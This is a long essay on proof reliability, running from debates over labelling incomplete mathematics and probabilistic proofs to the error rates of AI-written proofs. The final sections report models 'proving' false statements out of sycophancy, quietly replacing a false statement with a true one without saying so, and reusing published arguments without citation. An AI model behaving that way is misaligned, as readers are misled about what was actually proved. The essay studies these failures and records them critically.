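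Jaffe and Quinn traced much of the damage to how mathematicians assign credit. Once somebody has claimed a theorem, anyone who later supplies the missing proof gets credit only for "filling in the details", so few people bother. Nobody can safely build on the unproved claim either, and the subject stalls. Jaffe had seen this himself. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result about phase transitions in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues returned to the problem and eventually proved the result. Dobrushin and Minlos later published a retraction. A more famous example was William Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. Jaffe and Quinn called it a grand insight, but said that Thurston had never fully published the proof and that the claim had become a roadblock for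 many researchers.

They made four proposals, which they described as "truth in advertising":

1. Authors should either give complete proofs or say that the work is incomplete. If it is incomplete, a major share of the credit belongs to whoever proves the result. Referees and editors should enforce this.
2. Incomplete work should use different words: "conjecture" for "theorem", "predict" for "show" or "construct", and "motivation" or "supporting argument" for "proof".
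3. The title and abstract should ideally contain a word such as "theoretical", "speculative" or "conjectural".
4. Journals should publish a research announcement only as a summary of a full paper that a journal has already accepted. Authors who cite unpublished work should say whether it is an announcement or a complete preprint.

A label in the title, unlike one in the text, appears in every citation. Someone who sees the paper only in a bibliography can still tell that it should be used with care in a rigorous proof.

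### The replies

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published the article, printed fifteen short answers and a long essay by Thurston. Few respondents objected to honest labelling. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that authors should distinguish rigorous results from heuristic ones, but found the article's tone "too authoritarian" and its view of credit too narrow. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theorem on harmonic forms was faulty and better analysts had to repair it, but mathematicians still honour him for the idea. Mandelbrot accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting a "police state". Mac Lane wrote that "it is not mathematics until it is finally proved", and thought Jaffe and Quinn were too lenient towards speculation.

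The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that authors can't label gaps they don't know about. As far as Gray knew, the mathematicians in Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales had all done their best to publish correct statements, and referees and colleagues had endorsed those statements. Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite both missed a major mistake in Henri Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics, and Poincaré found it himself.

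Albert Schwarz objected that "conjecture" was too coarse a label. He had once guessed that the Jones polynomial, a quantity that helps tell knots apart, came from quantum field theory. A year later Witten gave a detailed heuristic proof. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rules both statements would be conjectures, though Witten's had far more behind it. Schwarz suggested several grades of word, from "pretheorem" down to "conjecture", and a set of standard notices for papers:

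| Notice | What the author declares |
|---|---|
| A | The paper contains a complete rigorous proof |
| B | The paper has no proofs or only sketches, but the author has proved everything in detail (variants say whether a written proof exists, is on its way, or will never come) |
| C | The paper is for physicists, and easily stated conditions would make its proofs rigorous |
| D | The proofs are rigorous but rest on results that have only heuristic proofs |
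| E | The proof has gaps, which the author believes need no essentially new ideas |
| F | The argument is heuristic, and the paper's methods cannot make it rigorous |

Notice D is valuable because it covers dependence on other people's work, which a reader can't judge from the proof alone. Morris Hirsch went further and imagined, perhaps not quite seriously, giving every theorem a number between zero and one, calculated from the type of proof, its age and the numbers of the theorems it relies on. A proof would gain trust after ten years without a reported error and lose some if thirty years passed without an independent proof.

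In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argued that mathematicians' product is human understanding rather than certified theorems. He compared a list of theorems to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which beginners with a computer often make and then find they did not want. Experts in a field know which published theorems are false and which proofs have holes, and much of this knowledge is never written down.

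Thurston also had evidence against the claim that missing proofs kill a subject. Early in his career he had proved, and largely published, a series of major theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers). Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. His papers were too hard for newcomers, and there seemed to be little credit left to win. With geometrization he therefore put more effort into explaining his methods, and mailed his lecture notes to about 1,200 people. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget he was defending his own work. He insisted that he had a complete proof that had survived a great deal of scrutiny, but that much of it was hard to write down for people who did not share his way of thinking.

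Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston was describing how mathematicians work at the centre of a field. Most mathematicians work far from the conversations there, or arrive decades later, and have only the literature. Thurston had cited Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed long before anyone had checked the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. The experts turned out to be right, but the proof did have a gap, and "incomplete" would have been an accurate label until Wiles and Richard Taylor closed it the following year.

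### Theorems with a price

Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, made the more radical suggestion that mathematicians publish the remaining doubt as a number and stop trying to remove it. Doron Zeilberger had helped develop algorithms that prove identities, such as formulas for sums of binomial coefficients. For a large class of these, a proof comes down to showing that a certain system of linear equations has a solution. The coefficients contain symbols such as $n$, which can make the system too slow to solve. Replacing the symbols with particular numbers makes it much quicker. The system has more equations than unknowns, so one chosen at random would be unlikely to have a solution. If the system can be solved for several values of $n$, the identity is almost certainly true.

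Zeilberger called this *semi-rigorous* mathematics. He imagined an abstract from about the year 2100 stating that Goldbach's conjecture "is true with probability larger than 0.99999", and that complete certainty would cost \$10 billion. Other authors could use such a result if they stated its price. If statement A costs $p$ to prove and statement B costs $q$, a theorem that depends on both would cost $p+q$.

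Doubts accumulate in the same way, and *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) calls this amplification of errors a practical problem with publishing probabilities. If an argument uses 10,000 results, each with probability 0.99999, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 90%. The scheme also fits Goldbach's conjecture poorly, because nobody has an algorithm that would settle it given enough time, as there is for Zeilberger's identities.

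George Andrews, an expert on the same kind of identity, replied to Zeilberger in an essay whose title ended "you've got to be kidding". *The Mathematical Intelligencer* published the reply alongside a reprint of Zeilberger's article (Zeilberger and Andrews, 1994). Andrews saw no evidence that mathematics was heading the way Zeilberger described. He asked for an identity that a computer had discovered, that mattered outside the study of identities, and that was too complicated for Zeilberger's algorithm to prove.

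Andrews and Zeilberger later clashed over real papers. According to Zeilberger's *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be* (2017), Andrews would not consider Zeilberger and Drew Sills's computational disproof of a conjecture of Hans Rademacher for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Zeilberger wrote that the disproof was conclusive "in the everyday sense of the word" but not rigorous. In 2008 Zeilberger and two colleagues worked on a conjecture that Andrews had made with David Robbins about counting highly symmetrical stacks of cubes. *A Proof of George Andrews' and Dave Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2008) gives the proof's status in the rest of its title, "modulo a finite amount of routine calculations". The three had reduced the problem to a finite computation that was too large to finish comfortably, and asked "why bother?", since it would be easy in twenty years. They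 finished it within three years, and Andrews accepted the rigorous version for the *Proceedings*.

### The four-colour and Kepler proofs

Computers had already made the meaning of "proved" less clear. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough for any map in which neighbouring regions must differ. A written argument showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer ruled these out one by one. The computation was exhaustive, but no reader could repeat it by hand.

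Thurston believed the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem came from people wanting to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether the proof was correct. Hirsch's reply suggests that correctness worried people too. He cited their 1986 account, which described 400 microfiche pages of diagrams and checks and about 1,200 hours of computer time. By 1981 one reader had checked about 40% of the key pages and corrected 15 errors. Another error turned up in 1984. Appel and Haken reported they had repaired every error within two weeks. Hirsch asked whether the theorem was proved in the same sense as the prime number theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, which removed that doubt.

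The Kepler conjecture of 1611 is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, consisting of a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the computing. The 99% expressed the referees' confidence after long study and did not come from a calculation like Zeilberger's. The journal published the proof anyway. Its editors adopted a policy of refereeing the human part of such proofs as usual and examining the computer part for precautions against error.

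In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to remove the last 1% of doubt by producing a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists errata found in the original proof during the project. The team finished eleven years later, in 2014. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) explains that the main formal statement reduces the conjecture to three large computations. A computer can check this reduction in about five hours, and the team verified the computations separately, using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

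### Probable primes

Mathematicians can put an exact number on the strength of inconclusive evidence that a number is prime. To run the Miller–Rabin test on an odd number $n$, one writes $n - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd, picks a random $a$ below $n$, and computes the remainders of $a^d, a^{2d}, a^{4d}, \dots$ on division by $n$, squaring each time. If $n$ is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the first $s$ remainders is $n-1$. For $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, we have $560 = 2^4 \cdot 35$, and the remainders are 263, 166, 67 and 1. The first is not 1 and none is 560, so 561 is certainly composite (it is $3\cdot 11\cdot 17$).

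Michael Rabin proved that if $n$ is composite, at least three quarters of the possible values of $a$ expose it. A composite number therefore survives 40 independent random rounds with probability at most

$$4^{-40} \approx 8\times 10^{-25}.$$

It is tempting to read this as the chance that a number which has passed 40 rounds is composite. But it is the chance of passing *given that* the number is composite. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, uses Bayes' rule to get from one to the other:

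$$P(\text{composite} \mid \text{pass}) \le 4^{-40}\cdot\frac{P(\text{composite})}{P(\text{prime})}.$$

The last factor is the odds against primality before the test. A random number near $10^{1000}$ has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being prime, so the bound after 40 rounds is about $2\times 10^{-21}$. A number made by multiplying two large primes is composite with probability 1, however many rounds it passes.

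Either way, for an ordinary number the remaining doubt is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long written proof. The philosopher Don Fallis used this comparison to argue that a small risk of error cannot be mathematicians' reason for rejecting probabilistic evidence, since they accept proofs that skip steps, proofs too long for one person to check and proofs that rely on computers. In *Probabilistic proofs*, he conceded that this does not settle the matter, because conventional proofs might offer some other benefit to knowledge. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he examined the possible benefits and found none that explains the rejection. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he was inclined to think that such results belong in the *Annals*.

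Easwaran answers that an ordinary proof is *transferable*, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps. Suppose an author lists 40 values of $a$ for which $n$ passes. A reader can recheck every one, but must still trust that the author chose them at random. Some composites pass for nearly a quarter of all values, so a dishonest author could list only those. The objection concerns what a community should publish, and Easwaran does not think it gives an individual who ran the test any reason for doubt. For primes, a sceptical reader can also easily fix the problem by drawing 40 new values of $a$.

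*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions* presents a different objection. If 40 rounds of the test give knowledge that $n$ is prime, then long odds alone should give knowledge that a lottery ticket will lose, which most philosophers deny. As Easwaran had already noted, the two cases differ because a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test, whereas a ticket-holder who reasons only from the odds would believe the same thing if the ticket were the winner.

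### Labels in software and databases

Mathematical software has labelled results in this way for decades. Many programs distinguish a *probable prime*, which has passed tests, from a certified prime, which comes with a proof. Wolfram's *Primality Proving Package* produces a certificate that a short independent program can check, so the user need not trust the code that produced it.

The word "probable" does not always come with a numerical probability. The algebra system Macaulay2 runs a fixed set of primality tests, so calling the function again adds no confidence, according to its *isPseudoprime(ZZ)* page. Nobody knows of a composite number that passes these tests, though mathematicians expect infinitely many to exist. Checking a primality certificate can also go wrong. A comment in the source code of GAP, another algebra system, repeats a warning that, for one complicated type of certificate,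 a bug in the checking program is much more likely than a composite number that passes the standard quick test.

SageMath, a free mathematics system, has a switch called `proof`, which is on by default and can be set separately for arithmetic, linear algebra, number fields and other areas. SageMath's source code defines "on" to mean that a result depends neither on luck nor on an unproved conjecture. When the switch is off, a result may depend on either, and the setting does not indicate which. SageMath's *Global proof preferences* gives speed as a reason to turn it off, since testing whether $10^{1000}+453$ is prime with proof required would "hang 'forever'".

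A number field is a number system made by adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions, and its class group measures how far unique factorization into primes fails there. The free program PARI/GP has a command that computes class groups quickly by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH). PARI/GP's *General number fields* warns that the answers may be wrong if GRH is false, and tells users to run a second command, `bnfcertify`, for an unconditional result, which can take exponentially longer. Belabas (2011), in *class group without units or grh*, cautioned that the first command is not strictly guaranteed to be correct even under GRH, so the label "true if GRH holds" slightly overstated the reliability of its results.

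The commercial system Magma has several proof levels, and for years two of them promised too much. Elsenhans and Voight (2026), in *Computing class groups and unit groups in Magma*, separate computations into five kinds:

- *formalizable*, which a proof assistant could in principle verify;
- *rigorous*, which allows rounding if someone has analysed the errors;
- versions of both that assume GRH;
- *heuristic*.

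Magma's default setting was supposed to give formalizable results for class groups, but a bug had switched off a necessary check. Its GRH setting relied on a numerical estimate without a rigorous error bound, so its results were not proved even under GRH. Version 2.29 fixes both problems. Elsenhans and Voight think it very unlikely that users ever received a wrong class group, because an incomplete search makes a key quantity wrong by a whole-number factor of at least 2, and the program required agreement within 5%. So the answers were probably right even though they were mislabelled. To test the repaired proof routines, Elsenhans and Voight stopped the search early on more than 10,000 number fields, which produced about 4,000 wrong class groups. The routines corrected some of the errors they encountered and stopped with a message at others.

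The LMFDB, a large online database of number fields, elliptic curves and related objects, attaches such labels to stored data. According to its reliability page for number fields, some class groups and unit groups depend on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and LMFDB marks these entries. It also qualifies its claims of completeness for elliptic curves. Over fields where mathematicians have proved that every elliptic curve is *modular* (linked to a certain kind of symmetric function), it claims to contain every curve up to a stated size. Over other fields, it makes this claim only for modular curves.

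Alpöge's November 2026 proof of GRH for Dirichlet L-functions affects these labels unevenly. Gary Miller's original 1976 test used no randomness but needed this hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same hypothesis, a number $n$ is prime if it passes the test for every $a$ up to $2(\ln n)^2$. Passing all these rounds now proves primality unconditionally. For $10^{1000}+453$ this takes about 10.6 million rounds, which is slow but feasible.

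PARI's warning and the LMFDB's marks still apply to most class group results. For a quadratic field, such as the rational numbers with $\sqrt{-5}$ adjoined, the estimate in Magma's GRH setting requires only the part of the hypothesis that Alpöge proved. But the programs also use a bound of Bach's to decide which primes to include, and in general that bound depends on GRH for other L-functions, which is still open.

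## How often are AI-written proofs wrong, and in what ways?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 unsolved problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups by result. A group can hold several papers; the 40 groups in theoretical computer science contain 73, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website. Each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to release the work.

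*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallied OpenAI's claims four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to about 234 of the 372 problems (63%), solutions of special cases for about 100 more (27%), and lesser progress on the remaining tenth, so calling all 372 "solved" would overstate its claims. The claimed full solutions amount to about 6% of the 4,000 problems attempted. About 78 of the results were counterexamples, and the rest were mostly general proofs, which usually take longer to check.

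OpenAI warned that the manuscripts in the collection were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning covered the collection as a whole, so readers could not tell from it whether a particular paper had issues. The first serious error became known within a day.

### The sign error

One of the manuscripts was meant to prove the Hodge conjecture for Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds. An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional relative of an elliptic curve. An eightfold has eight complex dimensions, and "split" is a technical condition on the variety. Weil classes are topological features of abelian varieties that have a certain extra symmetry. The Hodge conjecture, which is still open, predicts that these features come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations.

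The proof required a certain count to be zero. The model had written +1 instead of −1, and with the correct sign the count was not zero. Two terms of size 1 with opposite signs add up to 0, but if one of the signs is wrong, the true total is 2 or −2. The rest of such a proof can look normal because every later step can follow correctly from the wrong total.

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew the manuscript and two others. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. That left 719 documents, the number Huiberts counted.

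When a proof fails, the statement returns to the status it had before, so the withdrawal made the statement about Weil classes a conjecture again but did not refute it. Anyone who believes the Hodge conjecture should still expect the statement to be true. Refuting it would require an eightfold with a Weil class that does not come from smaller algebraic shapes, which would also disprove the Hodge conjecture.

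The two dependent papers are in a weaker position because they used the first paper's construction, so a different proof of its theorem would not necessarily restore them. Their own reasoning may have been faultless. Schwarz's notice D, for rigorous proofs that rely on results without rigorous proofs, would have described them well.

Other manuscripts in the release depend on one another too. One of the most striking addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proposed 62-page proof would show that no such algorithm exists, but it uses two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others,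 the chance that the full proof holds would be about 86%.

The risk was smaller for another central result. A 199-page manuscript, cited by four others in the release, proved that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof whose statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. In November, Alpöge's proof established the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is much stronger, so the 7/8 bound would still hold if the first proof failed.

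OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time as the withdrawals. According to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the changes repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one citation. Only some of these changes fixed errors in the ordinary sense. A proof with a repairable gap may have been essentially right, but a corrected statement means the author could not prove the original theorem as written. Leech and colleagues considered revisions on this scale normal for research mathematics. An OpenAI spokesperson called the process iterative and said the company would withdraw any paper it could not repair.

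Five weeks later, on November 12, there were still three withdrawals, all of papers without Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. The unchanged count is reassuring only to the extent that people had read the other papers. On October 7, a group of professional mathematicians had complained that nobody had asked for the work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Mathematicians who took that advice would not have been checking the papers for sign errors.

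### How many of the results had formal proofs?

Since all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code, it matters how many others did. Published figures run from 22% to about 45%.

| Figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 162, or 22% | Actu Alt Plus, October 8 | Manuscripts, out of 722, whose main result Lean has checked |
| 42% | Leech and colleagues, October 10 | Results with a complete Lean proof, in a tally of the 372 problems |
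| About a third | Quanta Magazine, November 11 | Results that came with formal proofs |
| About 45% | Xena, November 12 | Papers that came with any Lean code |

The figures disagree partly because they count different things. The badges in the *OpenAI Math Collection* mark groups of papers, so a group of four may count as formalized when Lean has checked the main theorem of only one of them. The formalized share of the 372 groups will therefore tend to be higher than the share of the 722 manuscripts. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) may even have divided a count of groups by the number of manuscripts, because 162 out of 372 is 44%, close to the figure from Leech and colleagues.

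The sources also differ in what they count as a formal proof. Buzzard's 45% includes papers with any Lean code. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main theorem. Subtracting these leaves about 252, or 35% of the 722 manuscripts, which is consistent with the "about a third" in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. However, Buzzard's count of 290 is only 40% of the manuscripts, not 45%. OpenAI also said it would add formal proofs as it obtained them, so counts from October and November may differ.

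On any of these counts, more than half of the release rested on informal proofs alone.

### A year of earlier claims

An earlier claim about AI results failed because the problems had already been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5, then the company's newest model, had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists online. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* explains that GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already answered ten of the questions Bloom had marked "open".

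Weil had misunderstood what the model had done; the proofs in those papers were not at issue. The label on Bloom's site made this an easy mistake. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Bloom explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil took it to mean that no one knew of one. Terence Tao and others drew the more modest conclusion that AI was useful for finding such papers.

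Google DeepMind then ran a more systematic test on the same list. Its Aletheia system, which writes a proof in prose, checks it and revises it, attempted 700 of the problems marked open. Its own checks left 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians could give 200 of them a clear grade.

| Grade | Candidates | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but an answer to a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 | 25% |
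| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

If we count answers that satisfied the wording of a problem but missed its point, 31.5% of the candidates were correct. If we exclude them, 6.5% were. For example, suppose someone asks whether $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ has a solution in whole numbers. The answer "yes, $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$" is correct but uninteresting, because the questioner obviously meant positive numbers. Erdős often posed problems briefly, in letters and talks, and left conditions like this for the reader to supply.

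Even among the 13 meaningful answers, most were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia found the earlier paper in some cases and rederived the known result in others. The study warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without indicating the source.

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was designed so that AI models could not find the answers in the literature. Eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, whose answers they had proved but not published. They released their proofs in encrypted form, with the key to follow about a week later, so that they could not change the answers afterwards.

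OpenAI attempted all ten problems and announced that six of its solutions had a high chance of being correct. It later agreed that one of the six was wrong, after the organizers published their comments and other mathematicians examined the solution. That solution was for the second problem, in representation theory, which asks whether a single function can make a certain integral finite and nonzero for every member of a large family of objects. OpenAI still thought the other five were probably right. Six solutions are too few to estimate an error rate, but OpenAI had consulted experts before announcing them, so specialists had missed the error too.

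Aletheia also took part, offering solutions to six of the ten problems. A majority of the experts Google consulted judged all six correct, but they were not unanimous about the eighth problem, so the judgment that its solution is correct is a majority opinion.

*A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) reports three days of work with several AI agents, some drafting proofs and others looking for flaws in them. It gives each problem one status for the mathematics and another for how far anyone had validated it, and treats four of the ten problems as mathematically closed. The two labels show readers when an author believes an argument is complete but checking is unfinished.

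Complaints about credit grew as the results became more important. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reproduces a mathematician's objection that closely related ideas were in the literature but "not appropriately referenced" in the model's paper. The objection was about how much of the argument was new, which is hard to judge when an author does not cite its sources. Nobody disputed that the conjecture was false.

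OpenAI followed this in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company chose problems on which the main result had "seen no progress" for at least a decade, and put the cost at under \$2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent \$2,000 on without success. An outside audit of the ten results found a lemma with a reversed condition, and mathematicians again complained about citations.

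A reversed condition in a lemma can be harmless or can invalidate the proof. For example, $x^2 \le x$ holds for every $x$ between 0 and 1. If an author writes "for every $x \ge 1$" instead, the lemma is false at $x = 2$. But if the rest of the proof uses the lemma only for numbers between 0 and 1, the error is a misprint and the theorem still follows. An auditor therefore has to check every use of the lemma before deciding how serious the error is.

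### Which errors would a formal proof catch?

The errors so far fall into five kinds. The third column of the table applies only if someone has tried to write a complete formal proof of the result.

| Kind of error | Example | Would a formal proof catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local slip | The wrong sign in the paper on eightfolds | Yes, at the faulty step |
| False lemma | The reversed condition in the August results | Yes, because the lemma as written has no proof |
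| Missing hypothesis | Schoenfeld's bound without the condition $x > 59$ | Yes in the code, but the prose may still omit it |
| Misread problem | 50 of Aletheia's 200 graded answers | No |
| Known result presented as new | GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | No |

Proof assistants are best at catching local slips and false lemmas. In the paper on eightfolds, a formal proof would have required showing that the count is zero, and no tactic could have validly proved that from the correct signs. The kernel would also reject any proof of a false lemma, however plausible the lemma looked and however many readers had missed the error. These checks apply only to what someone has formalized. If the Lean code covers only a corollary, the lemmas behind the main theorem remain as uncertain as before.

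Formalizing a result can expose a missing hypothesis, but a written summary of the result can still omit one. Schoenfeld's bound on $|\psi(x) - x|$ is false for small $x$. At $x = 2$ the left-hand side is about 1.31 and the right-hand side about 0.03. Someone who tries to formalize the bound without the condition $x > 59$ will fail, and the failure will lead them to the condition. But they can also get a formal proof accepted by adding an assumption to the statement. Before November 2026, a Lean proof of Schoenfeld's theorem would have had to assume the Riemann hypothesis. An abstract that reported the bound without that assumption would have been wrong even though the code was correct. Some of OpenAI's 14 revisions made assumptions and dependencies of this kind clearer.

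The kernel cannot detect that a problem has been misread. It would accept a formal proof that $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ has a solution in whole numbers, because $a = b = c = 0$ is one. A person has to compare the formal statement with the intended question to catch the mistake. For the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. AI systems also make mistakes when they translate mathematics into formal statements. In May 2026 Meta published a paper that claimed to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was "riddled with errors", in the words of Quanta Magazine.

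A proof assistant's kernel does not check novelty, so only a literature search can catch a known result presented as new, and finding no match is weak evidence that the result is new.

A reader also can't infer much about the damage from the kind of error. One wrong sign invalidated three papers, whereas a misread problem often leads to a true theorem that doesn't answer the original question. Errors that a formal proof would catch are not necessarily the most common. In the Aletheia study, a formal check would have removed the 137 flawed candidates and left 63, about four fifths of which still failed to address the intended problem.

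### From cases to a rate

OpenAI's withdrawal rate was 0.4% (three of 722), and Aletheia's rate of flawed candidates was 68.5%, but the two figures are not a fair comparison of the models' reliability. Mathematicians graded nearly every candidate that Aletheia produced. OpenAI's manuscripts had already passed whatever selection the company applied, and the 0.4% counts only errors that somebody found. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

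The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model tries $N$ problems and really solves $T$ of them. For each problem it has not solved, let $f$ be the chance that it nevertheless writes a wrong proof that survives every check before release. If all the correct proofs survive as well, the share of wrong results in the release is

$$\frac{f\,(N-T)}{T + f\,(N-T)}.$$

The table below uses $N = 4000$ and takes the 372 results that OpenAI released as the denominator. Its last column assumes that the 42% with complete Lean proofs are all correct, so all the wrong ones are among the remaining 216.

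| $f$ | Wrong results | Share of all 372 | Share of those without a complete formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 1% | 2% |
| 1% | 37 | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 191 | 51% | 88% |

These are illustrations, since nobody outside OpenAI knows $f$. They show that a collection can be unreliable even when the checks catch almost every failure, if the model fails at most of what it tries. At $f = 1\%$ the checks stop 99 of every 100 failures, yet a reader who picks an unformalized result at random has about a one in six chance of picking a wrong one. Willison's question about the August release was a good one for the same reason. Ten results from twelve attempts would deserve more trust than ten from a thousand, if the checks were equally good.

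The Aletheia study allows a rough estimate of $f$ for one system. The system attempted 700 problems and gave technically correct answers to at least 63. On the other 637 or so, it passed at least 137 flawed proofs, or about 22%. At that rate, some 3,600 unsolved problems would have yielded about 800 wrong proofs in OpenAI's case, more than twice the number of results in the whole release, so OpenAI's process must have been much stricter. The two systems are also nearly a year apart, and models improved a great deal in that time.

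Having specialists completely check a random sample of unformalized manuscripts would give a better estimate. If 50 such papers contained no serious error, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the unformalized papers were wrong. The October withdrawals cannot give such a bound, because readers chose which papers to examine and no one counted the ones they found correct.

### Human papers

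Human mathematicians make all five kinds of error, though the data on how often they do are poor. The largest recent count comes from the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. When the startup Axiom Math formalized it in late 2026, its system found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. Many of the papers had been in print for decades. All the errors were minor and correctable, and none of them invalidated the theorem.

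These 96 errors resemble OpenAI's 14 revisions more than its three withdrawals. They also came from a check of every step, which finds slips that ordinary readers miss or silently correct. Checking every step of OpenAI's unformalized papers would very likely find many more errors than the first day's reading did, and most might be just as harmless.

Serious errors reach the best journals as well. In 2022 the *Annals of Mathematics* published a paper by Prasit Bhattacharya and Nitu Kitchloo on the stable Adams conjecture, a question in topology. They later retracted it. They explain in *Stable Adams Conjecture and Higher Associative Structures* that they had implicitly used an inverse to a map that was an equivalence. The later steps needed this inverse to be functorial, which means compatible with the other maps in the construction, and no such inverse exists. The proof relied on a false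 lemma that the paper never stated, so referees had no sentence to question. A formal proof would have required the authors to write the lemma down.

Uncertainty about long human proofs can last for years. Helfgott's 2013 proof about sums of three primes had some problems in its first version. He believed he had fixed them, but the full argument grew to more than 500 pages, and few people could confirm it. A formal verification followed on November 10, 2026. By comparison, the wrong sign in the paper on eightfolds was public for less than a day.

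AI-written papers can appear much faster than human-written ones. Readers spent years checking Appel and Haken's one proof, whereas OpenAI released several hundred papers on a single day. Even if AI-written papers had serious errors no more often than papers in a good journal, the number of unchecked wrong papers would grow much faster than the number of readers.

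## Can models and readers recognise a wrong proof?

When a proof has no formal version, its label depends on a judgement that the argument holds. That judgement now often comes from a model, either the one that wrote the proof or a second one that graded it. One simple test of a model's judgement is to ask it to prove a false statement. Any proof it presents must be wrong, so the failure is clear without reading the argument.

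### Proofs of false statements

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built such a test from that year's high-school competitions. They used GPT-5-mini to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then reworded the results and discarded the unsuitable ones, which left 504. In one example, the original task was to prove that every polynomial of a certain kind has a non-real root, and the altered task is to prove that all the roots of such a polynomial are real.

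GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it still "proved" 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. Researchers call this tendency to agree with what the user asserts *sycophancy*. It was worse on hard problems. On proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the true version, and 47.7% of the time when it could not. The 47.7% figure is the better guide to research, where the model usually has no solution to start from.

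Telling the models to check the statement first helped a good deal: DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 points. But the gains came mainly from answers that replaced the false statement with the true one and gave a sound proof of that, without telling the reader about the change.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) describes a research-level successor called BrokenArXiv. It contains 87 false statements, made by altering claims in the abstracts of papers from February to April 2026. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot prove the statement. The last column below shows how the same models did on research questions with a definite answer, such as a number or a formula.

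| Model | Passed on false statements | Correct on research questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% | 59.8% |
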